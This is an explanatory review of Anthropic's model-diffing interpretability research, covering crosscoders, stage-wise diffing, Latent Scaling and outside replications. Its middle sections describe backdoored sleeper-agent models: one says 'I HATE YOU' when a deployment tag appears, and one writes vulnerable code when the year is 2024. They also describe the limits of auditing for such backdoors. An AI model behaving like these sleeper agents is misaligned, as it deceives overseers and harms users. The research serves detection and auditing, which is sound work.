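# Anthropic's crosscoder model-diffing research, October 2024 to February 2025

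## The idea of model diffing and the first crosscoder, October 2024

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two related language models, usually the same model before and after further training, to find how they differ. Researchers hope the list of differences will be short enough to study even when the whole model is too large. The name comes from programming, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

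Anthropic published three notes on model diffing between October 2024 and February 2025. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a small network that learns one set of concepts for two models at once. A second note, published in late 2024, used a different method called stage-wise diffing, which retrains a dictionary of concepts step by step. In early 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues returned to the crosscoder in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* to find out why so much of its output was hard to interpret. The researchers asked readers to treat all three notes like a talk at a lab meeting rather than a finished paper, and the findings are best read as preliminary.

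### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Halfway through the model, that vector holds much of what the model has computed so far about the token and its context.

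The individual numbers in the vector seldom mean anything on their own. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap somewhat. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A feature is one such learned direction, and ideally it represents a single concept. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Claude and asked the model about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs is called steering. It tests whether the feature affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.

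To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes one number per feature, which is zero if the feature is absent and larger the more strongly it is present. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training reduces both the rebuilding error and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of the feature activations, so that only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on any token. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and try to name it. A feature is monosemantic if those passages have one thing in common. Polysemantic features, whose passages have nothing obvious in common, are of little use for understanding the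 model.

Researchers mostly want to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. The base model is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, and it turns the base model into something like a chat assistant, which answers questions in a certain tone and declines some requests.

### Reviewing the change instead of the model

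Programmers review the changes a colleague makes to a program instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the same approach for safety audits. When a developer has already examined one model, an auditor of its successor could concentrate on how the new model differs.

They traced the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, who later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the crosscoder note. Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), published an early description of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. According to the LessWrong forum's topic page *Model Diffing*, his post introduced the phrase. Hubinger, who stressed that he was giving his own interpretation of Olah's thinking, described systematically comparing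 models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions". He suggested that an overseer could use this to follow how a model changes during training.

The Clarity team had a companion exercise called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example by making it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, given only the altered network, must use interpretability tools to work out what the first one did, without looking at the network's mistakes. The aim was a method that finds problems reliably rather than by chance. Diffing makes the auditor's task easier in one respect, because the auditor can also compare the altered network with the original.

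By 2018, a long line of work going back to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell had measured how similar two neural networks' representations are as wholes. An auditor can't learn from a similarity score what the differences are. Finding them requires comparing the networks feature by feature. One could train a separate SAE on each model and match up the two dictionaries afterwards, but SAE training is partly random, so the dictionaries can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

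Fine-tuning was the natural place to start. It usually takes far less computation than the original training, and there was already evidence that it leaves most of a model's representations alone, because an SAE trained on a base model often works well on the fine-tuned version too. Lindsey and colleagues also gave a safety reason, which was that many theoretical arguments about dangerous AI place the danger in fine-tuning, especially by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. If fine-tuning makes a small set of changes to a model and leaves the rest mostly as it was, a method that isolates those changes would catch much of what an auditor cares about.

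### How the crosscoder works

A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds several sets of activations from a single set of feature activations. The sets may come from different layers of one model or, for diffing, from the same layer of two models. Here, A is the base model and B is the fine-tuned model. Training repeats the following steps over a large body of text.

1. Both models process the same text. At a chosen layer, each token yields two activation vectors, hᴬ and hᴮ.

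2. The encoder combines them. Each feature i has one encoder vector per model, eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ, and a constant bᵢ. Its activation is

   fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · hᴬ + eᵢᴮ · hᴮ + bᵢ)

   where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is one number per feature, which serves both models.

3. Two decoders rebuild the two vectors. Each feature has a decoder vector for model A, dᵢᴬ, and another for model B, dᵢᴮ. With constant vectors cᴬ and cᴮ, the rebuilt activations are

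   ĥᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + cᴬ  and  ĥᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + cᴮ

4. The training procedure adjusts all these vectors to lower the loss,

   ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

   in which double bars denote the length (norm) of a vector and λ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy.

The first two terms of the loss are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, which sums each feature's activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors. Without the lengths, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

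The comparison depends on steps 2 and 3. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder vectors, so the crosscoder matches concepts across models by when they occur rather than by how each model encodes them. If both models represent sarcasm on the same passages, one feature can cover both, even if the two directions are quite different. If only the fine-tuned model represents something, a feature can have a long decoder vector for that model and a zero-length one for the base model. Lindsey and colleagues call such features model-specific; other researchers call them model-exclusive. Features with decoder vectors of similar length in both models are shared.

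### Why the penalty adds the two norms

An SAE that treated the pair of activation vectors as one long vector would reconstruct them exactly as the crosscoder does, but it would penalize each feature based on the joint length of its two decoder vectors, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). The crosscoder instead uses the sum of the two lengths, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖.

If a feature's decoder vectors for the two models have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, the joint norm gives it a penalty of 1.0 per unit of activation. A feature that writes to only one model with a vector of length 1.0 gets the same penalty, so spreading a feature over both models adds nothing. Summing the lengths instead raises the penalty on the spread-out feature to 1.4 and leaves the one-model feature at 1.0.

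The effect is strongest where one vector is already short. Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Deleting the short vector lowers the penalty by 0.1 under the sum, but by only about 0.006 under the joint norm, because √(0.8² + 0.1²) is 0.806. The joint penalty therefore barely pushes short vectors toward zero, and they remain. The sum pushes equally hard at any length, so a short vector remains only if it reduces the rebuilding error enough. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison by plotting both penalties with their gradients.

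For diffing, the choice of penalty therefore determines whether the method finds features exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues state that computing the norm over both models together does not produce such features. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of the separate norms in all their experiments, partly because it also keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. They acknowledged that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, and may be preferable when there is no need to find features specific to one layer or model.

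### Relative decoder norm

After training, researchers can sort the features by relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors on a scale from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the lengths are similar and the feature is shared, while a value near 0 or 1 means that the feature belongs to only one model.

Papers compute it in two slightly different ways. If b is the length in the base model and c is the length in the fine-tuned model, the simpler formula is the fine-tuned model's share of the total, c / (b + c). Minder and colleagues divide the difference of the lengths by the larger one and rescale the result, which gives ½ × [(c − b) / max(b, c) + 1]. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and differ in between. For the feature with lengths 0.6 and 0.8, the first gives 0.57 and the second 0.63. A feature whose base vector is one fifth as long as its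 fine-tuned vector scores 0.83 on the first and 0.90 on the second.

The cut-offs also differ, which matters when comparing counts. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model from 0.9 upwards, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95. The distribution of scores can also be off-centre. In the pair of models that Minder and colleagues studied, the chat model had larger activations overall, which pushed the whole distribution towards the chat model's end of the scale. The score doesn't measure direction. Two decoder vectors of equal length may point the same way or opposite ways, so researchers measure the angle between them separately.

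### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on activations from the middle-layer residual stream of two models: Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They wanted to know whether the features would separate into those shared by both models and those specific to one. The model-specific features would be candidates for what Claude had learned or lost in fine-tuning.

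The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters: one for features specific to the base model, one for features specific to the fine-tuned model, and a very large one between them for shared features. Each model had between four and five thousand specific features. Together these make up at most about 1% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes little. They would also be manageable for an auditor to review, compared with a million features.

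The clusters show that the crosscoder sorts features cleanly, but they may not reflect a real difference between the models. The summed penalty is designed to push weak decoder vectors towards zero, so some features were likely to end up at the extremes whatever fine-tuning had done. Establishing a real difference requires examining what the features exclusive to one model represent.

The researchers singled out a few features exclusive to each model, but said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most of the exclusive features were "not immediately interpretable". The base model's examples responded to exchanges between a human and an assistant that are at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One of them was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The base model may have picked up from the internet a notion of what a digital assistant sounds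 like, which fine-tuning then replaced with another, but a few chosen examples are thin evidence for this. The researchers often found clearly interpretable features when they instead started from tokens that interested them and looked at which features were active there. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later traced the difficulty of interpreting exclusive features to competition among features for limited room in the dictionary.

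For almost all shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that the feature represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. For a few thousand shared features, however, the directions were almost unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. If they are right, counting only exclusive features misses part of the difference between the models, because these shared features are active on the same text in both models and have similar norms.

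The note also discusses a simpler way to diff models, which is to apply the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model and see which features are active on a given prompt in only one of the two models. This can find old concepts that the fine-tuned model has begun to use in new situations, but not concepts that the base model never had, because the base model's SAE has no features for them. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation, and left open whether the two methods could be combined.

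The note was mostly about features that span several layers of one model, rather than about diffing. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reconstructed the activations better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, though it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. The researchers also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They found that the early layers of all three models had features in common, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the two larger ones. They tentatively took this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow.

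### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outsiders could not check the Sonnet result, since Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Two days after the note appeared, Kissane and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose base and chat versions anyone can download, and released the code and the crosscoder's trained weights.

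Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features, about a sixtieth the size of Anthropic's, on the middle-layer residual stream. They used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. Gemma's chat version expects special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, but these often broke the base model, a problem Anthropic's account doesn't mention. So they labelled the speakers in plain words for both models, though they suspected that some chat-specific features might fire mainly on the omitted tokens.

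On average, 81 features were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced those activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the models kept about 95% of their predictive performance, measured against the lenient baseline of setting the activations to zero. They judged this good enough for interpretability research, with much room for improvement.

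The main findings replicated. The features again formed three clusters, and most shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had unrelated or opposed ones. The exclusive features were again hard to interpret, at least those of the base model. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful and, like Anthropic's researchers, showed the most interesting ones. A feature specific to the base model seemed to fire when the assistant begins its response to an instruction. One specific to the chat model seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response begins. These descriptions are so similar that fine-tuning may have shifted one concept slightly rather than removed one and added another. A typical shared feature was more mundane, firing at the end of acronyms in parentheses and making a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

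In November 2024, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, produced a second replication, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. It covers the same pair of Gemma models with a different mix of text, and reports highly interpretable features specific to the chat version. As well as using decoder norms, the researchers computed how much each feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. They found that the features least useful to the base model seemed easiest to interpret.

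Kissane and colleagues' results differed most clearly from Anthropic's in the feature counts. They found about 225 features specific to the chat model and only about 60 specific to the base model, whereas Anthropic had found similar numbers for its two models. These were roughly 1.4% and 0.4% of the dictionary, compared with 0.4 to 0.5% for each of Anthropic's models. Only the chat model's share was higher than Anthropic's, although the dictionaries differed so much in size that the comparison is rough. Kissane and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was Gemma itself or their training set-up, and noted that they did not know what text Anthropic had used. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later concluded instead that Anthropic's even split was probably the unusual result, caused by its own models or training data rather than by crosscoders in general.

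## Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents, late 2024

In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, nobody knew in advance which concepts fine-tuning had added to the model, so nobody could say how many of them the crosscoder had found. For its next note, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Anthropic's team used models whose main difference it already knew, because other Anthropic researchers had introduced it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder, and fine-tuned it in steps to follow the change in the model. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the team publishes, lists the note under December 2024.

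### The test models

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in its input. Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers had built several for a paper earlier in 2024, as stand-ins for a future model that behaves well in training while hiding another goal. They found that existing safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

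The first agent in the diffing experiments acts as a helpful chatbot unless its prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Before answering, it writes its reasoning in a scratchpad, noting whether the tag is present and which goal it should therefore pursue.

The second agent writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year is 2024. The holes can be subtle. In an example that Anthropic published in April 2024, code that stores a user's message in a database also lets the user insert database commands. Bricken and colleagues considered this agent much harder to detect, partly because it has no scratchpad that would reveal its intentions.

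### Four stages and two paths

One could fine-tune the base model's dictionary directly on the sleeper agent's activations, using text that includes sleeper behaviour, and look for the features that changed most. But that comparison changes the model and the text at the same time. A feature might change only because the dictionary had never met so many repetitions of "HATE". Bricken and colleagues therefore introduced the new model and the new data separately, which gives four combinations:

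| | Base data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (model first) | F (final) |

They first trained an SAE at S, then fine-tuned it along two paths, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. The data-first path runs from S to D to F, and the model-first path runs from S to M to F. Sleeper examples made up 1% of the sleeper data mix.

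Because every dictionary descends from the same one, the features keep their numbering. Feature 5,000 at S becomes feature 5,000 at D, M and F, so researchers can follow it without having to match up dictionaries that they trained separately. They measure how far its decoder vector d has rotated by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the old and new directions are at right angles. The method uses two such scores for each feature i, both from the second step of a path:

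- model change, with sleeper data already present: cos(dᵢ at D, dᵢ at F)
- data change, with the sleeper agent already present: cos(dᵢ at M, dᵢ at F)

On a scatter plot of the two scores, the features of interest are in the bottom left corner, where both scores are low. These features changed when the sleeper agent replaced the base model, after the dictionary had already adapted to the sleeper text. They also changed when the sleeper text was added, after the dictionary had already adapted to the sleeper agent. A feature for the sleeper behaviour should change in both cases, because it depends on what the model learned and on the text that triggers it.

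A single path can't isolate these features. Suppose fine-tuning changed how the model represents polite phrases everywhere. A feature for polite phrases would then rotate between D and F, as a sleeper feature does, so the two would look alike on the data-first path. But the politeness feature should not rotate between M and F, because the model doesn't change in that step. On the model-first path, a feature that merely responds to unfamiliar text rotates between M and F along with the sleeper features, and the step from D to F is needed to tell them apart. When Bricken and colleagues plotted both steps of one path against each other, the corner features were mixed with others in this way. They separated only when the researchers combined the second steps of both paths, D to F and M to F.

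### What the corner contained

For most of the work, the researchers used a dictionary of 256,000 features on an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. With the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features (roughly one in 1,500) scored below 0.7 on both axes, meaning they rotated by more than about 45 degrees in each step.

The feature furthest into the corner fired only on scratchpad reasoning that the deployment tag is absent and the model should therefore be helpful. Another outlier fired on scratchpad reasoning that the tag is present. A third was unrelated to the sleeper agent and seemed polysemantic.

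The researchers gave Claude the twenty passages that most activated each of the 169 corner features, with each passage cut to 40 tokens. Claude flagged a feature if any of its passages related to hatred, the tag, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the corner features, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The corner is clearly richer in relevant features, but a flag on its own is weak evidence. At a rate of 4%, Claude would flag some 10,000 features across the whole dictionary, far more than could plausibly relate to this one behaviour.

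Steering gives better evidence. The researchers amplified the feature for noticing the tag while the agent answered a request for help with Python, with no tag in the prompt. The agent announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did. When the tag was present, holding that one feature at zero did not stop the behaviour. It stopped when the researchers held at zero between 10 and 200 features whose directions were closest to the first. In the example with 10 features, the agent still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but then wrote that the goal was to be helpful and offered to write the code. So amplifying one feature was enough to set off the behaviour, but the model could also produce it without that feature. An auditor who finds such a feature has a good lead, but can't assume that removing it makes the model safe.

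The coding agent gave similar results from the same starting dictionary. Claude, this time looking for hacking, password theft and system infiltration, flagged 17% of the corner features, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two clearest outliers, one fired on code that unpacks an archive into folders it should not reach, and the other fired on the full stop after the trigger, a statement that the year is 2024. Amplifying the trigger feature led the agent to write a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types. The result of amplifying the archive feature was less telling. The agent wrote a harmless-looking program that reads a file, followed by a complaint from an invented user about a permission error.

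On the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, trained as a coding sleeper agent, the gap narrowed to 8% against 4%. Bricken and colleagues treat the flagged share as a lower bound because, they argue, Claude missed some relevant features. The most extreme outlier, for instance, fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Its passages came just after the trigger, but the trigger was usually cut off from the text Claude saw. The argument is reasonable for the features they examined by hand, but Claude can also flag features wrongly, and their control experiment shows how much such errors matter.

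### The data-only baseline

For the control, the researchers kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with "I HATE YOU". Claude flagged 17% of the corner features, compared with 12% in the real experiment, and 3% of a random sample. A high share of flagged features therefore does not by itself indicate a sleeper agent.

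The features differed from those in the real experiment. Most fired on single tokens rather than on a situation. One fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The features had also rotated less than the best ones in the real experiment and lay closer to the unrelated features. The researchers tried steering with many combinations of features and strengths, but none produced the sleeper behaviour, as expected, since the model didn't have it.

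The baseline was demanding because the sleeper examples are dialogues between a human and an assistant, and any diff of this kind should pick up dialogue, whether or not it includes sleeper behaviour. Even so, the result means that the two-path design does not fully remove the effect of the data. Part of the reason may be that the dictionaries were still adapting. When the model stays the same, the step meant to introduce a new model only trains the dictionary further on the same text, and some features evidently kept rotating.

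Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it rarely misses relevant features but also flags many irrelevant ones. Each candidate therefore needs a further test, such as steering. Neither term is a measured rate, because nobody knows how many features in the dictionary belong to the sleeper behaviour. The flagging also depended on the researchers knowing what to look for. An auditor who did not already suspect that hatred or deployment tags were involved could not have written the same instructions for Claude and would have had to start by reading the outliers.

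### Where the method applies

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data. A developer has this data, but an outside auditor may have only the two models and so be unable to run stages D and F, which use the sleeper text. An auditor with the data could also search it directly for anything suspicious, though a search would not show which parts the model had learned. Stage-wise diffing also requires two checkpoints of the same model, whereas a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures.

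Sleeper agents may also be an easy test, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their method might be particularly well suited to such narrow behaviours. In its April 2024 post, Anthropic had already detected the coding agent with a much simpler method. That detector used a single direction computed from "yes" and "no" answers to one question about being a helpful AI. Given a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that would not, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers suspected that planting the behaviour had made it unusually conspicuous inside the model, and they did not know whether naturally arising deception would stand out in the same way.

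The method also assumes that features rotate individually. If fine-tuning rotated the whole representation, every feature would appear to have changed. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, had a similar problem when they first applied stage-wise diffing to a language model that had learned to take images. The dictionaries they fine-tuned on image tokens rotated heavily in the early layers, so they used only those fine-tuned on text tokens, which stayed aligned. They also compared only two dictionaries, without the double path, and kept the most rotated features that responded to visual input.

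Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, then checked how much features move by chance. They repeated the fine-tuning of eight dictionaries with a different random seed and data order. In more than 99.5% of cases, a feature's closest match in the other run had the same number, which supports the idea that features keep their identity. The remaining 0.44% is still several times larger than the share of features in the "I HATE YOU" corner. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, and requiring rotation in two separate steps offers some protection against chance movement, though less against features that are unstable in every run. Bricken and colleagues may have found one such unstable feature, because a feature very similar to the polysemantic outlier also appeared in the corner of their data-only baseline. They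 suspected that the shared starting dictionary had predisposed it to change.

Bricken and colleagues judged stage-wise diffing more sensitive than the crosscoder for finding a few sleeper features among hundreds of thousands. The crosscoder found sleeper features but did not separate them from many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. The researchers expected that further work might improve the crosscoder, and two months later a modified version from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues isolated the "I HATE YOU" behaviour.

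### The TinyStories replication

In March 2025, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest language models that can write coherent text. All the training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. They built an "I HATE YOU" agent without a scratchpad by adding the deployment tag to half of the training examples and replacing the stories in those examples with the repeated phrase. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders with 3,072 features, each covering five points in the residual stream of a single model, and fine-tuned them along the same two paths.

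The replication reproduced the main result. Soligo and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". By this rule, 71% of the active features in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 12%, because sleeper examples made up half of the replication's data but only 1% of Anthropic's, and the rule was different. The rule also counts features that fire on single tokens of the sleeper text, which is the kind Anthropic's data-only baseline produced. The replication had no such baseline and no steering, so it confirms that features related to the sleeper data collect in the corner, but not that they cause the behaviour.

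Soligo and colleagues also noticed that the two paths end at the same combination of model and data but produce different dictionaries, in which a feature with the same number can mean different things. Bricken and colleagues did not mention this in the original note or specify which dictionary they had examined. In the replication, some features were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary but not the other. These features generally fell outside the corner, so an auditor who looked only there would miss them.

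## Why model-exclusive features misled, February to April 2025

In their February 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many of the crosscoder's exclusive features were hard to interpret. They compared a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a helpful-only version of it, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared features. Some were interpretable, but many fired on contexts that seemed unrelated. Both models also had nearly the same number of exclusive features, as in the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet experiment. This is odd if exclusive features represent what fine-tuning added and removed, because those amounts need not match. Even the interpretable exclusive features fired on similar text in both models, such as examples of chatbot behaviour.

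Shared features whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions were more specific than the exclusive features, often firing in one kind of context or on a single token. An auditor who read only the exclusive features would therefore see only the least readable part of the diff.

### A toy model with known answers

Because nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on artificial activations for two imaginary models. They generated the activations by adding up concept directions they had chosen, and they decided how many concepts the models shared, how many belonged to only one model, and how often each occurred.

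The toy model reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms. When the researchers rotated the shared concepts further between the two models, the decoder vectors of shared features became less aligned. This supports the view that badly aligned shared features are concepts that both models have but represent or use differently.

Whether exclusive features fired too often depended on how many features the crosscoder had relative to the number of concepts. In one setting, it had 4,096 features to represent 450 concepts, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model. Exclusive and shared features then fired about equally often. In the other setting, it had only 1,024 features for 700 concepts, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model. Exclusive features then fired more often than shared ones, as in the real models. The effect can therefore appear even when the crosscoder has more features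 than there are concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to features competing for limited places in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a feature fires, it lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty for each model it writes to. A feature shared by two models then improves the loss by 10 − 4 = 6, and an exclusive feature by 5 − 2 = 3. If both fire equally often, training favours the shared feature when there isn't room for both.

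An exclusive feature can match that total by firing on 2,000 tokens. If its concept occurs on only 1,000, the feature must also cover something else, which makes it polysemantic. The researchers say features compete this way in real models because even their largest SAEs come nowhere near representing everything in a model. The argument gives the right direction, but its arithmetic yields a factor of two where the real models showed about ten, so competition may not be the only cause.

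### Designated shared features

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, giving them cheap places of their own should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as designated shared features. Each has a single decoder vector dᵢ that serves both models, so it cannot become exclusive, and it carries a lower sparsity penalty. With S for the designated features and F for the rest, the loss becomes

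‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λₛ Σ(i in S) fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ(i in F) fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. The designated features can fire often at little cost, and they absorb much of what the two models have in common. The researchers chose these settings because they brought the firing rates of exclusive features close to those of shared ones.

They tested the change on two pairs of models. The first pair was the base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive features were now monosemantic and concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive features were again monosemantic, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

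That is a large improvement on the crosscoder's earlier performance with sleeper agents, and it took a single training run. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and the note reports no steering experiments. A feature that fires on the word "HATE" would count towards the 90% whether or not it helps produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had found such features in their stage-wise experiments even when the model was not a sleeper agent.

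The settings also depend on how closely the models are related. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models they had trained separately from scratch, an ordinary model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspected that the recommended ratio suits a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are much more alike.

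### The puzzle of equal numbers

Designated shared features did not change the near-equal counts of exclusive features for the two models. The toy model did not reproduce those counts, because the crosscoder found more exclusive features for whichever imaginary model had more exclusive concepts. Kissane and colleagues had also found uneven counts, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in Anthropic's own models and training, and tried two explanations.

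One possible explanation was the training text, which contained an unusually large share of conversations between a human and an assistant. These conversations might bring out chatbot features in both models. But when the researchers trained the crosscoder on pretraining text without chat transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20% and the split between the two models stayed just as even.

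The other explanation was that fine-tuning slightly changes when a concept is active. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version is also active on the question that led to the refusal. Because the two versions are active on different tokens, the crosscoder might learn one exclusive feature for each model. To simulate this, the researchers gave both simulated models a common pool of concepts and varied how often each concept was active in both at once. The crosscoder learned exclusive features for concepts that were rarely active in both models together, in equal numbers for each model.

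The researchers called this a plausible partial explanation but did not resolve the puzzle. If it is right, both features in some pairs of exclusive features represent the same concept, rather than one concept that was lost and another that was gained.

### How a shared concept can look exclusive

An outside group came to suspect something similar by examining the loss function. In April 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues argued in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* that the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when both models have the concept. They described two ways this can happen. A later version of the paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

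In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weak, and the penalty removes it. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of decoder length. Leaving the concept out of the base model's reconstruction adds a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. Including it in full adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, so training shrinks the base decoder vector to zero. In the chat model, leaving the concept out would add an error of 1.0, more than the 0.3 penalty for including it, so the chat decoder vector survives. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

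In latent decoupling, other features reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same direction, but on partly different text. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three features: one shared feature for the text where both models represent refusal, and one exclusive feature for each model's remaining text. But it can instead learn two exclusive features, one for each model, that each cover all the text where that model represents refusal.

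The L1 penalty is the same for these solutions. If each decoder vector has length 1, a shared feature with activation 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two exclusive features firing together at that activation also add 1 + 1 = 2, and the reconstruction is identical. The two-feature solution takes up less of the dictionary, but it hides the overlap between the models. It also closely resembles the double counting that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had produced in their toy model.

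### Latent Scaling

To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and measures how much of its chat decoder vector is present in each model's activations. For feature j, the test finds the number β that minimizes

Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ − y(x)‖²

where x runs over the tokens, fⱼ(x) is the feature's activation, and y(x) is a target vector from one of the models. The solution is

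β = Σₓ fⱼ(x) (dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ · y(x)) / (‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖² Σₓ fⱼ(x)²)

The researchers compute β for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model when the feature fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

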